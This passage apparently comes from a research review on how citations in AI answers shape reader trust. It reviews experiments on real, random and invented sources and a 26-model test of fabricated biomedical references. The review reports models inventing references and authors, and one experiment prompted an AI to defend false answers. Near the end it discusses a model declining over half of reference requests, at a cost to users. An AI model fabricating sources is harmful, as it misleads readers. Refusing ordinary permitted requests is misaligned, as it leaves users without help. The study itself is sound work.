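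All this is true of readers who check. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked an answer's random citations trusted it no more than an answer without citations. But if readers check a tenth of the citations in the example, 270 of the 300 invented ones go undetected, and the shortfall in true claims drops only from 90 to 81. Checking may reduce it even less. Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, and if they checked because they already had doubts, the readers with the most misplaced trust are the least likely to check.

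Ding and colleagues suggest that being able to check a citation makes an answer seem more trustworthy, whether or not the reader checks it. A hasty check can also go wrong. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, earlier researchers found that invented references often combine real authors with fictitious titles, so a reader who searches only for the author will find a real person, quite possibly in the right field.

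The objection would succeed if software checked every reference before the reader saw it. Invented sources would then rarely reach anyone, so it would hardly matter that readers don't check.

### Readers may learn to discount citations

A reader who has learned the correct ratio and gives cited claims a credence of 0.77 no longer trusts them too much on average, because 77% of them are true. But the reader still trusts claims with invented citations 0.17 too much and claims with real citations 0.13 too little. Although these errors cancel out over the 700 claims, that doesn't help a patient who ignores a warning based on a real trial.

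According to Harris, people who hesitate to believe what they find online avoid some false beliefs but also miss true ones, and some give up on a question because sorting real sources from fake ones would take too long.

It is also hard for readers to learn how much to discount. How often assistants invent sources probably varies from one assistant to another, and between answers written from memory and answers based on a search. It also changes as developers release new models, so someone fooled by an early chatbot may now be too suspicious of a system that copies its references from pages it has opened. Readers who never check sources also get little feedback.

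The history of other media gives some reason for optimism. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise how far our use of recordings depends on social norms, and that the history of photographic manipulation offers important precedents. References also depend on norms, since a scholar who invents a reference risks disgrace. A model has no such reputation to lose, but its developer does, as does anyone who passes the reference on.

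Harris recommends paying attention to the channel information arrives through. A reader could trust quotations software has copied from a document, and treat references a model wrote from memory as leads. That would restore most of the value of real citations if the assistant's display showed which were which.

### An invented source for a true claim seems harmless

If a claim with an invented source is true, the reader ends up believing something true, perhaps more firmly than before. Philosophers have an answer to this, though it won't persuade everyone. Harris defines knowledge as warranted true belief, where warrant is whatever separates knowing something from merely being right about it, and argues that fakes can destroy the warrant even when the belief is true.

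Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares deepfakes with a well-known philosophical case in which a driver passes through an area full of barn façades, happens to look at the only real barn, and correctly believes it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, because he would have formed a false belief by looking at almost any other "barn" there. Someone who reads a real citation among many invented ones is in much the same position. A reader who relies on an invented citation for a true claim is worse off, like a driver who looks at a façade that happens to hide a real barn.

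A more practical reply is that readers can't confine their extra confidence to the claims that are true. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the distance between a reader's confidence in a claim and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. When an invented citation raises a reader's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the score falls from 0.16 to 0.01 if the claim is true and rises from 0.36 to 0.81 if it is false. Over the 180 true claims and 120 false ones with invented citations, the reader's total score falls by 27 on the true claims and rises by 54 on the false ones. So the objection is right about a single true claim, but a reader who trusts invented citations in general becomes less accurate overall.

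The loss shrinks as assistants get more accurate. If 95% of an assistant's claims were true, a reader who assumed a ratio of 6 would raise their confidence in a claim from 0.95 to 0.99 on seeing an invented citation. They would then put the chance of error at less than 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 20. That hardly matters in conversation, but it is a serious mistake when the claim is about the dose of a drug.

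### A misread real source may mislead more

If an assistant cites a real trial for the opposite of what the trial found, a reader who searches for the title will find it and may well stop there, more confident than before. Looking up the source also won't expose an unfaithful citation, which the model adds after answering from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the result "a misleading facade of credibility".

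AI answers may also often cite real sources that don't support their claims. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers may lack adequate support from their sources.

This objection is largely correct, but the conclusion still holds, because invented sources can add misplaced trust even if misattribution adds more. Which does more harm depends partly on how often readers check that a source exists. Imagine 300 claims that cite invented sources and another 300 that cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. If readers check whether one source in ten exists, they miss 270 of the invented sources and all 300 misattributions. If they check nine in ten, they miss only 30 invented sources but still miss all 300 misattributions. Misattribution therefore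 becomes the larger problem as readers routinely check that sources exist.

However, a careful reader can open the misread trial, discover the mistake and learn what the trial did find. If the paper is invented, the reader has nothing to check, and after a failed search may still wonder whether it is fake or just hard to find.

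## Experiments on whether real and invented citations raise trust

Three experiments have measured whether people trust an AI answer more when it shows sources.

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice, read the answers, which software cut to at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one per answer or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. For 110 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the addresses were the top Google results for the text of the answer. The other 87 got addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite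 a page about baking bread. The Google search came after ChatGPT had answered, so some of the relevant pages may not have supported the answers.

In the same month, Li and Aral began a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, recruited to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with clickable links. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased each answer was. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

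*When Should I Trust This?* describes an experiment from June 2025 with 5,151 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day. The answer appeared either alone or above one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence, a row of source icons, or source icons with wording about how much sources agreed. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

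### How much sources add

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation, and 8.17 for answers with five. The researchers had expected five citations to do better than one, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, was about 2.3, so citations raised ratings by a little less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants also rated answers to factual questions about 0.37 points higher than other answers, which is about as much as adding one citation raised ratings.

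Li and Aral found a smaller effect. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12, both less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Another group saw uncertain passages highlighted in colour, which lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger change than links produced.

The main regression makes the evidence for these gains look stronger than it is. It treats 44,343 ratings as independent, but each participant gave nine of them, and someone who trusts one answer will tend to trust the next. Li and Aral also ran a better test, randomly reshuffling the group assignments 500 times and counting how often a difference at least as large as the real one appeared. It appeared 3% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing, whereas the regression put both probabilities below 0.1%. Both gains are still statistically significant at the 5% level, but the true uncertainty is about twice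 what the regression implies.

Ding and colleagues' regression, which uses 3,040 ratings from 303 people, has the same weakness, and they did no such reshuffling. It estimates that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, after adjusting for age, politics and similar characteristics. If the uncertainty is again about twice as large as stated, the result is still statistically significant, but only narrowly.

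Source icons did less well in *When Should I Trust This?*. They had the second-highest trust ratings of the six formats but significantly beat only one, a confidence percentage, by 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants in the percentage group saw a figure of only 30%, so the difference may be due more to the percentages than to the source icons. Neither source icons alone nor icons combined with wording about agreement had a significant advantage over an answer with nothing below it.

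### Whether bad sources work as well

The published abstract of *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports that citations increased trust, "a result that held true even when the citations were random". The regression results are less clear. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones and only 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The researchers don't test whether the 0.13-point gain differs from zero. Judging by the group sizes, its standard error is about 0.1 even if all the ratings are independent, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

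The unadjusted averages fit the abstract better. They show a gap of 0.41 points between all cited answers and uncited ones, compared with about 0.28 in the regression, so the raw gain from random citations may be nearer 0.25. Even that gain would probably not be statistically significant after accounting for repeated ratings by the same people.

The lower rating for random citations is puzzling. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until a participant moved the mouse over it, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. If seeing the address were the only reason for the gap of 0.27 points, each check would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points. But answers whose random citations participants had checked still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Participants also didn't become more suspicious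 of later answers after checking a random citation. The most likely explanation is that the people who happened to get random citations were slightly less trusting to begin with. If the uncertainty is doubled, the gap is no longer statistically significant. The gap is therefore weak evidence that readers respond to the quality of a source they haven't looked at.

Trust did not differ significantly between checked random citations (7.55) and no citations (7.73, p = 0.38), but a real difference is still possible. The figures are compatible with anything from about 0.6 points less trust to 0.2 points more with checked random citations.

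Comparing uncited answers with answers whose random citations nobody checked would be more useful, but neither the paper nor its supplement includes that comparison. The researchers have released every question, answer and rating, so someone could still make it.

Li and Aral's test of bad links is better because the same people saw both valid and bad links. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers prepared a second version in which one link was replaced with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Each participant in the group with links saw three of these altered answers and four with valid links. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points and willingness to share by 0.01, and neither difference was statistically significant. The true loss of trust could still be about 0.05 points, which would cancel half the average gain from links, but there is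 no sign of a large penalty.

Participants don't seem to have noticed the bad links. They spent no more time and made no more clicks on pages with bad links than on other pages. They spent the most time on whichever answer came first, so they were most likely to notice a bad link there. Even in that position, a bad link didn't lower their trust.

This supports the idea that a source's existence matters little to trust, but the test was mild because each altered answer had only one bad link alongside good ones. The irrelevant pages were real, so they tested misattribution rather than fabrication. The broken links are closer to what a model produces when it invents an address, though a reader might assume the page had moved.

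### How often participants checked

Even one answer in ten may overstate how much participants checked, because Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever the mouse passed over the number and the address appeared. This could happen by accident, and participants didn't have to open or read the page.

Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one during the experiment. In the group with one citation per answer, 24 of 96 people checked at least once, compared with 59 of 101 in the group with five. More citations may have made people more curious, but five citation numbers are also easier to move the mouse over by accident. Participants checked about as often at the end of the ten questions as at the beginning.

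The abstract describes "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which suggests that checking caused distrust. Ding and colleagues' theory, which treats trust as the absence of monitoring, implies instead that people check an answer's sources because they already doubt it. The lack of any later drop in trust fits this explanation better, but the experiment can't establish which caused the other because participants chose whether to check.

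### Do sources make people believe false answers?

Li and Aral conclude that the design of an AI search page can increase trust in inaccurate information, and Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) repeat this conclusion in *The Rise of AI Search*. The conclusion goes further than the experiment. The text of each answer was the same for everyone and only the links changed, so the statement above a bad link was usually no less accurate than it was without that link. People trusted those answers more when they had links, and one bad link made little difference. The experiment didn't compare the effect of links on true and false answers.

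However, two of the nine answers contained accidental errors when Google produced them. The answer about how governments fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower tax rates, which are policies against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer about vaccines gave a much narrower age range for a booster than its source recommended. Li and Aral left both answers out of the test of bad links but kept them in the comparison of answers with and without links.

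Links significantly raised trust on only three topics: inflation, whether AI will replace jobs, and whether civilian oversight of police affects crime. People therefore trusted the partly wrong answer on inflation more because it had links, even though the title of one source should have made them doubt it. Links had no significant effect on trust in the faulty vaccine answer, and two cases are too few to show whether links raise trust in false answers as much as in true ones.

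*When Should I Trust This?* tests false answers more directly, using ones the researchers wrote on purpose. Before learning which answers were correct, participants trusted correct answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones. A misleading source could do harm when people judge answers this poorly. Participants' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not differ significantly among the four formats that expressed confidence, one of which also showed sources.

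Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. This is mildly reassuring, since any trust the icons had added did not last once participants learned that an answer was wrong. But readers of AI answers are rarely told which ones are wrong. The experiment also had no bad sources, and participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the icons to check the sources. It therefore can't show what happens to trust when someone discovers that a source is fake.

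In interviews for the same study, one participant who had previously followed AI links to websites that didn't exist said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The remark suggests that even someone who knows about fake links can take a link as a sign that the system looked something up, though the study interviewed only eight people, all under 30.

### Why the results differ

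The three results are probably compatible, although they look different. Allowing for repeated ratings, Ding and colleagues' estimate for relevant citations could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third of a standard deviation. Li and Aral's estimate of 0.08 falls within that range and is more reliable because it comes from a much larger sample.

Source icons did not beat a plain answer, but that isn't strong evidence against an effect of 0.08 standard deviations either. The published statistics imply that only about 520 people saw source icons alone and about the same number saw a plain answer, and each person rated one answer. A comparison of that size would detect a true effect that small only about a quarter of the time, and less often after correcting for the number of formats compared.

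The studies' designs may also have produced real differences in their results. Ding and colleagues' participants asked about things they wanted to know, whereas many of Li and Aral's read about political disputes on which they already had opinions. Links had no significant effect on trust in the answers about gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare, but they did raise trust in those about policing, which is also a political subject, so prior opinions can't be the whole explanation. Icons in a screenshot may persuade less than working links because readers can't use them to check anything.

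All three experiments used an answer without sources as the baseline, but such answers are becoming unusual. Aral and colleagues found that in 2025 Google's AI answers showed references 92% of the time, except on Covid, where the figure was 50%. For someone using search, the quality of the sources now matters more than whether an answer has any.

The experiments support the premise that citations make readers more confident, but the increase is small. Ding and colleagues found a gain of 0.39 points, about 4% of the distance from 1 to 10, and Li and Aral found a gain of about 1.5% of the distance from 1 to 7. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, and none of the experiments asked readers for a probability. In the earlier example of an assistant that makes 1,000 claims, a citation raised the reader's credence from 0.6 to 0.9. If it raised credence only to 0.64, the reader would expect 192 of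 the 300 claims with invented citations to be true, when 180 are. That overestimate is 12 claims, compared with 90 in the original example. The same reader would be much too doubtful of the claims with real citations, 90% of which are true.

Li and Aral found that links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology.

Ding and colleagues' results support the premise that readers seldom check sources, at least when they have nothing at stake. The premise that it matters little whether a source exists rests mainly on Li and Aral's experiment with altered links. None of the experiments tests how models use invented citations, because the researchers chose the bad sources themselves.

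No participant saw a convincing invented reference like the one GPT-4.1 gave Niimi, so the experiments did not test whether readers trust such references as much as real ones.

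## How citations affect checking and decisions

Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, mostly measured what people said about answers rather than what they did with them. Other researchers have measured reliance, usually by recording whether people's final decisions match the assistant's answer. Matching a wrong answer is a mistake, so an experiment has to count cases where the assistant is right separately from cases where it is wrong.

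### Physicians and an assistant that shows its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a textbook before it answers a multiple-choice question, then shows the passages it cites. Each physician was given 16 questions. For each one, they answered alone, saw CORA's answer and passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

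Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. It isn't clear how much the citations contributed to the gain, because no group saw CORA's answers without them and no group reconsidered the questions without CORA.

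Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often physicians kept their answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. They were 64.3% and 64.6%, but they varied greatly with what the physicians thought of the passages.

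| Physician's view of the passages | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians were much more likely to take good advice and much less likely to resist bad advice. The figures for bad advice come from only 48 decisions, and their 95% confidence intervals are wide (17–53% and 79–100%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

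The cause of the difference is less clear. The physicians themselves judged whether a passage was supportive after seeing CORA's answer. Someone already starting to accept that answer may have read an ambiguous passage as supportive, in which case being persuaded led to the rating, rather than the passage's support leading to persuasion. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their subject.

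They call the pattern "grounding miscalibration" and treat it as a safety risk, but most of the deference was reasonable. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and by majority vote at least one passage seemed supportive for about 85% of CORA's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so apparent support was modest evidence that CORA was right. In the top row of the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 disagreements. Even when no passage seemed supportive, it was right in 50 of 75.

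Across both rows, the physicians missed 61 chances to correct a mistake and gave up 17 right answers for wrong ones after bad advice. If every decision counts equally, they lost more by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. A hospital might worry more about the 17 cases, since those patients would have been better off if the physician had not consulted CORA.

All of CORA's passages came from real documents, so the experiment is evidence about apparent support, not invented sources. The physicians had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so they made their errors after looking at the evidence. Getting readers to open a source therefore does not protect them from a real passage that seems to support a wrong answer. An invented paper has no passage to show, but its title can also seem to support a claim. It is unknown whether a title alone would sway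 a physician as much.

### When sources protect readers from wrong answers

In an earlier experiment, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recruited 308 American adults online in August 2024. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from a fictitious assistant, Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three links to sources, and one with both. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them all real and relevant.

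| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding sources to a bare answer cut agreement with Theta's wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with its right ones by six. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

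Adding sources to a bare wrong answer made participants less likely to accept it, but raised their rating of how well Theta had justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answer also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. Researchers who had collected only these ratings might have concluded that sources make people more gullible.

The sources probably helped because of their content. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. Similarly, the physicians kept their own correct answers in 23 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA's answer. The two experiments are therefore more consistent than their main results suggest. Real sources protect readers who can see that the text doesn't support the answer, but they can mislead readers when the text appears to support it.

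An invented source can't protect anyone in this way, because it has no text that could contradict the answer. Discussing their own result, Kim and colleagues similarly expect that junk sources or broken links would not help, and think these could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

### How often people check

Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had sources. On questions that Theta got wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they had opened a source, 24.2% when they had left the sources unopened, and 19.5% when there were no sources. Part of this difference may arise because people who open sources differ from those who don't. Participants who had opened a source still gave Theta's wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time.

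People seem to check more when someone is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and these participants opened sources 63.8% of the time. The rate in the online experiment was 25.8%.

In ordinary use the rate can be far lower. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of users and found that only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to check. But Ouyang and Narechania observed 12 students who had been told to judge whether the answers were accurate, and the highest click rate for any of the nine systems was still only about 12%. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, giving average ratings above 4 out of 5.

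People say they are more careful than this. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, only 39 of 1,000 American AI users said they never verified answers. Both findings could be true, because the most common method respondents reported was looking for more information online, which doesn't require opening the sources the assistant cited.

People might check an assistant's answers more often if it admits doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025. Six people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure". Every answer had a button that opened either a page matching the answer or an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of the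 others. After looking, they accepted 57.8% of answers with a matching page and 16.1% of answers with an unrelated one.

An expression of doubt may plausibly make people look, but a pilot with six participants is too small to establish this, and its figures are hard to reconcile. The overall acceptance rates imply that, when participants hadn't opened the linked page, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated page but only about 62% of those with a matching page. The two kinds of answer should have looked the same until someone pressed the button. Sohn and colleagues also used real pages for the unrelated links, to avoid distracting participants with error messages, so the pilot doesn't show how people react when they find that a source doesn't exist.

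### What readers check against

Checking an answer also depends on what the reader can compare it with. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search results help people recognise invented content, meaning false statements rather than false references. Each of 560 Americans rated the accuracy of nine chatbot answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Three answers were accurate, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. One group saw only the questions and answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

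Without search results, participants gave slightly wrong answers an average rating of 3.66 and badly wrong ones 3.01. The averages fell to about 3.4 and 2.6 both for participants who were shown results and for those who searched for themselves. Those who searched also rated accurate answers higher, at 4.16 compared with 3.98, while those who were shown results did not. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer, so the benefit might disappear on subjects that the web covers badly. Participants also rated answers without having to act on them. Those who searched were required to, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would search if they had the choice.

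Unlike an assistant's citations, these search results didn't depend on the chatbot's answer, because the researchers searched for the question. A reader who searches this way can discover that a claim is false without first checking whether the cited paper exists.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of helping people check answers against a document. Their 162 participants judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers had planted false answers, which made up 30% of the total on average. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by an AI model.

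| Aid for checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups, but the share of errors they caught did differ greatly. Judging from the averages, participants caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the AI explanation. The AI explanation group offset its missed errors by accepting nearly all the right answers, so its overall accuracy would have been much lower if more of the answers had been wrong.

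The explanations in this experiment come closer to invented evidence than the sources in the other experiments. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted that AI to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway, but whenever it defended one, it gave participants support that the article didn't contain. Participants who saw these explanations trusted them about as much as the other groups trusted the real text. They also trusted the AI that gave the answers more than the group with the full article did (5.4 versus 4.1 out of 7).

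Evidence specific to a claim can help people judge it without making them more accepting in general. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's statements about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind them. In its experiments, people tended to rate correct statements as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect ones as less accurate. For incorrect statements, the citations also worked better than showing the computer code, possibly because the steps were easier to read.

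### Lower trust without less reliance

Readers may still use an answer even when an interface makes them more sceptical of it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that splits a chatbot's answer about a set of scientific papers into claims and tries to match each one to claims and evidence in the papers. It also shows which claims have no match and which relevant claims from the papers are missing from the answer. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with source citations for another. In each task, they edited a draft of about 300 words written by a language model and could question the chatbot about four papers on Mars exploration.

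People trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22), but they relied on it about as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues scored reliance from 0 to 1 by how much of the draft's wording people kept, with 1 meaning no edits. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without. People who trusted the model more tended to edit less in the ordinary interface, where the correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57, but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

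Lack of time is one likely reason. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time as a constraint. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that learning a crowded new interface distracted participants from editing.

The design of the test may also explain some of the gap. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, but the reliance score came from a separate draft, so participants had to apply their doubts about the answers to the draft. The score also counts words changed rather than errors removed, so someone who checked every claim and corrected one crucial number would appear to have relied on the draft almost completely. With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. It gives good support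 for the claim that detailed evidence can lower trust, but weaker support for the claim that people ignored what they had learned.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on scepticism and reliance, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with AI advice. To make people more careful, the researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, they became more confident after deciding badly.

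### Designing an interface for checking

The most promising change is to show the relevant passage next to the claim instead of only a link. In a study by Irons and colleagues, participants worked faster with three paragraphs than with a whole article and were about as accurate, although the paragraphs seemed to work less well for answers that drew on several parts of the text. Showing passages would also expose many invented sources, provided that software copies the text from stored documents, as Anthropic's citation feature does, instead of the model writing it.

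Displaying the source passage does not solve the problem that CORA's users had, where real text only seemed to support the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when a search has found little, that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and that require an explicit check before a physician changes a decision. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because people may be less inclined to open the sources after reading a convincing explanation.

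Developers may have little commercial reason to adopt such designs. Nahar and colleagues found that participants who saw search results liked the chatbot less, rating it about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 among those who didn't. The NASA researchers found PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface. By contrast, Irons and colleagues found that the AI explanations led people to miss the most errors and trust the system most.

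## Invented papers and court cases

Few readers check whether a source exists, but researchers have used software to check many millions of references in language models' answers and in published papers. The software's settings affect the rates of invented references that researchers report.

### How to check whether a paper exists

The software first puts the title in lower case and removes punctuation, so that trivial differences don't matter. It then searches several indexes, because none of them covers everything. Common choices are Crossref, which holds the details publishers supply when they register a DOI; PubMed, which covers biomedicine; and broader catalogues such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar.

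Real reference lists contain typing errors, so citation-checking software can't require an exact match. It scores the similarity of two titles from 0 to 1 and accepts a reference if the score is above a threshold, often 0.9. One popular method doubles the number of characters that match in sequence and divides the result by the combined length of the titles. Suppose an assistant cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as "Why Large Language Models Hallucinate". The titles have 31 and 37 characters, including spaces, and 31 match, so the score is 62/68, or 0.91, and the reference passes. That seems fair, but different papers can have titles this similar, so someone needs to check the near matches.

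*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for a threshold of 0.9. Only 0.4% of references from published papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models. But references to real papers can still fail. One conference paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", and searches for that title found nothing. The work exists, with the same authors and conference, under a title more than three times as long.

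Failing to find a title is therefore weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist. When Xu and colleagues ran their software on published papers, it flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid.

If the reference includes an identifier, the software also checks whether it leads to the same work. In the test described below, a model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and the heart, but with a PubMed number that belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

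### A test of 26 models

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, describes a test using 69 passages from published biomedical papers. The researchers removed one reference from each passage and asked the models to supply it, with the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and had no web search. The researchers sorted the 24,518 usable responses into four classes.

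| Class | What it means | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The 55.4% average therefore reflects the researchers' choice of models as much as it reflects language models in general. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

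Even when a paper was real, the model often listed the wrong authors. Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Usually the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. One likely reason is that people tend to refer to a paper by its first author, so that name appears in training data next to the paper's subject far more often than the full list does. A reader who searches only for the title will not notice the false names.

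Models that find real papers about equally often can differ greatly in how often they get the details right. Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references in 77.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Opus 4.6 had the best overall record of the 26 models, but it got every detail right in only 54.6% of its responses.

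The test was lenient in one way, because any real paper counted, whether or not it supported the passage. A model could do well by naming a famous paper on roughly the right subject. The test may have been harsh in another way, because in 50 of the 69 passages the researchers had removed a reference that was itself invented and had got into print, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. But adjusting for the mix of passages did not materially change the results. The models rarely repeated the printed inventions and generally made up new ones.

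### How declining changes the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined 52.1% of requests, on the grounds that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic details. Invented references made up 10.2% of all its responses, but 21.3% of the responses that contained a reference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time and invented 13.0% of its responses. Opus 4.8 invented 10.2% if the count includes refusals and 21.3% if it doesn't, so Sonnet 4.5 does worse on the first measure and much better on the second. The 21.3% figure is the right one for someone who already has a reference from Opus 4.8, because refusals have no bearing on whether that reference is real. The 10.2% figure is more useful for predicting how many invented papers a given number of requests will produce.

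Neither figure reflects what the user loses when a model refuses to answer. Per 100 requests, Opus 4.8 named about 38 real papers, while Sonnet 4.5 gave about 77 verifiable references and some partial matches. Sonnet's user gets about twice as many real papers and three more fake ones. Whether that is better for the user depends on whether they will check the references. Opus 4.8 may also have declined the passages it was least likely to answer correctly, in which case forcing it to answer would have raised its rate above 21.3%.

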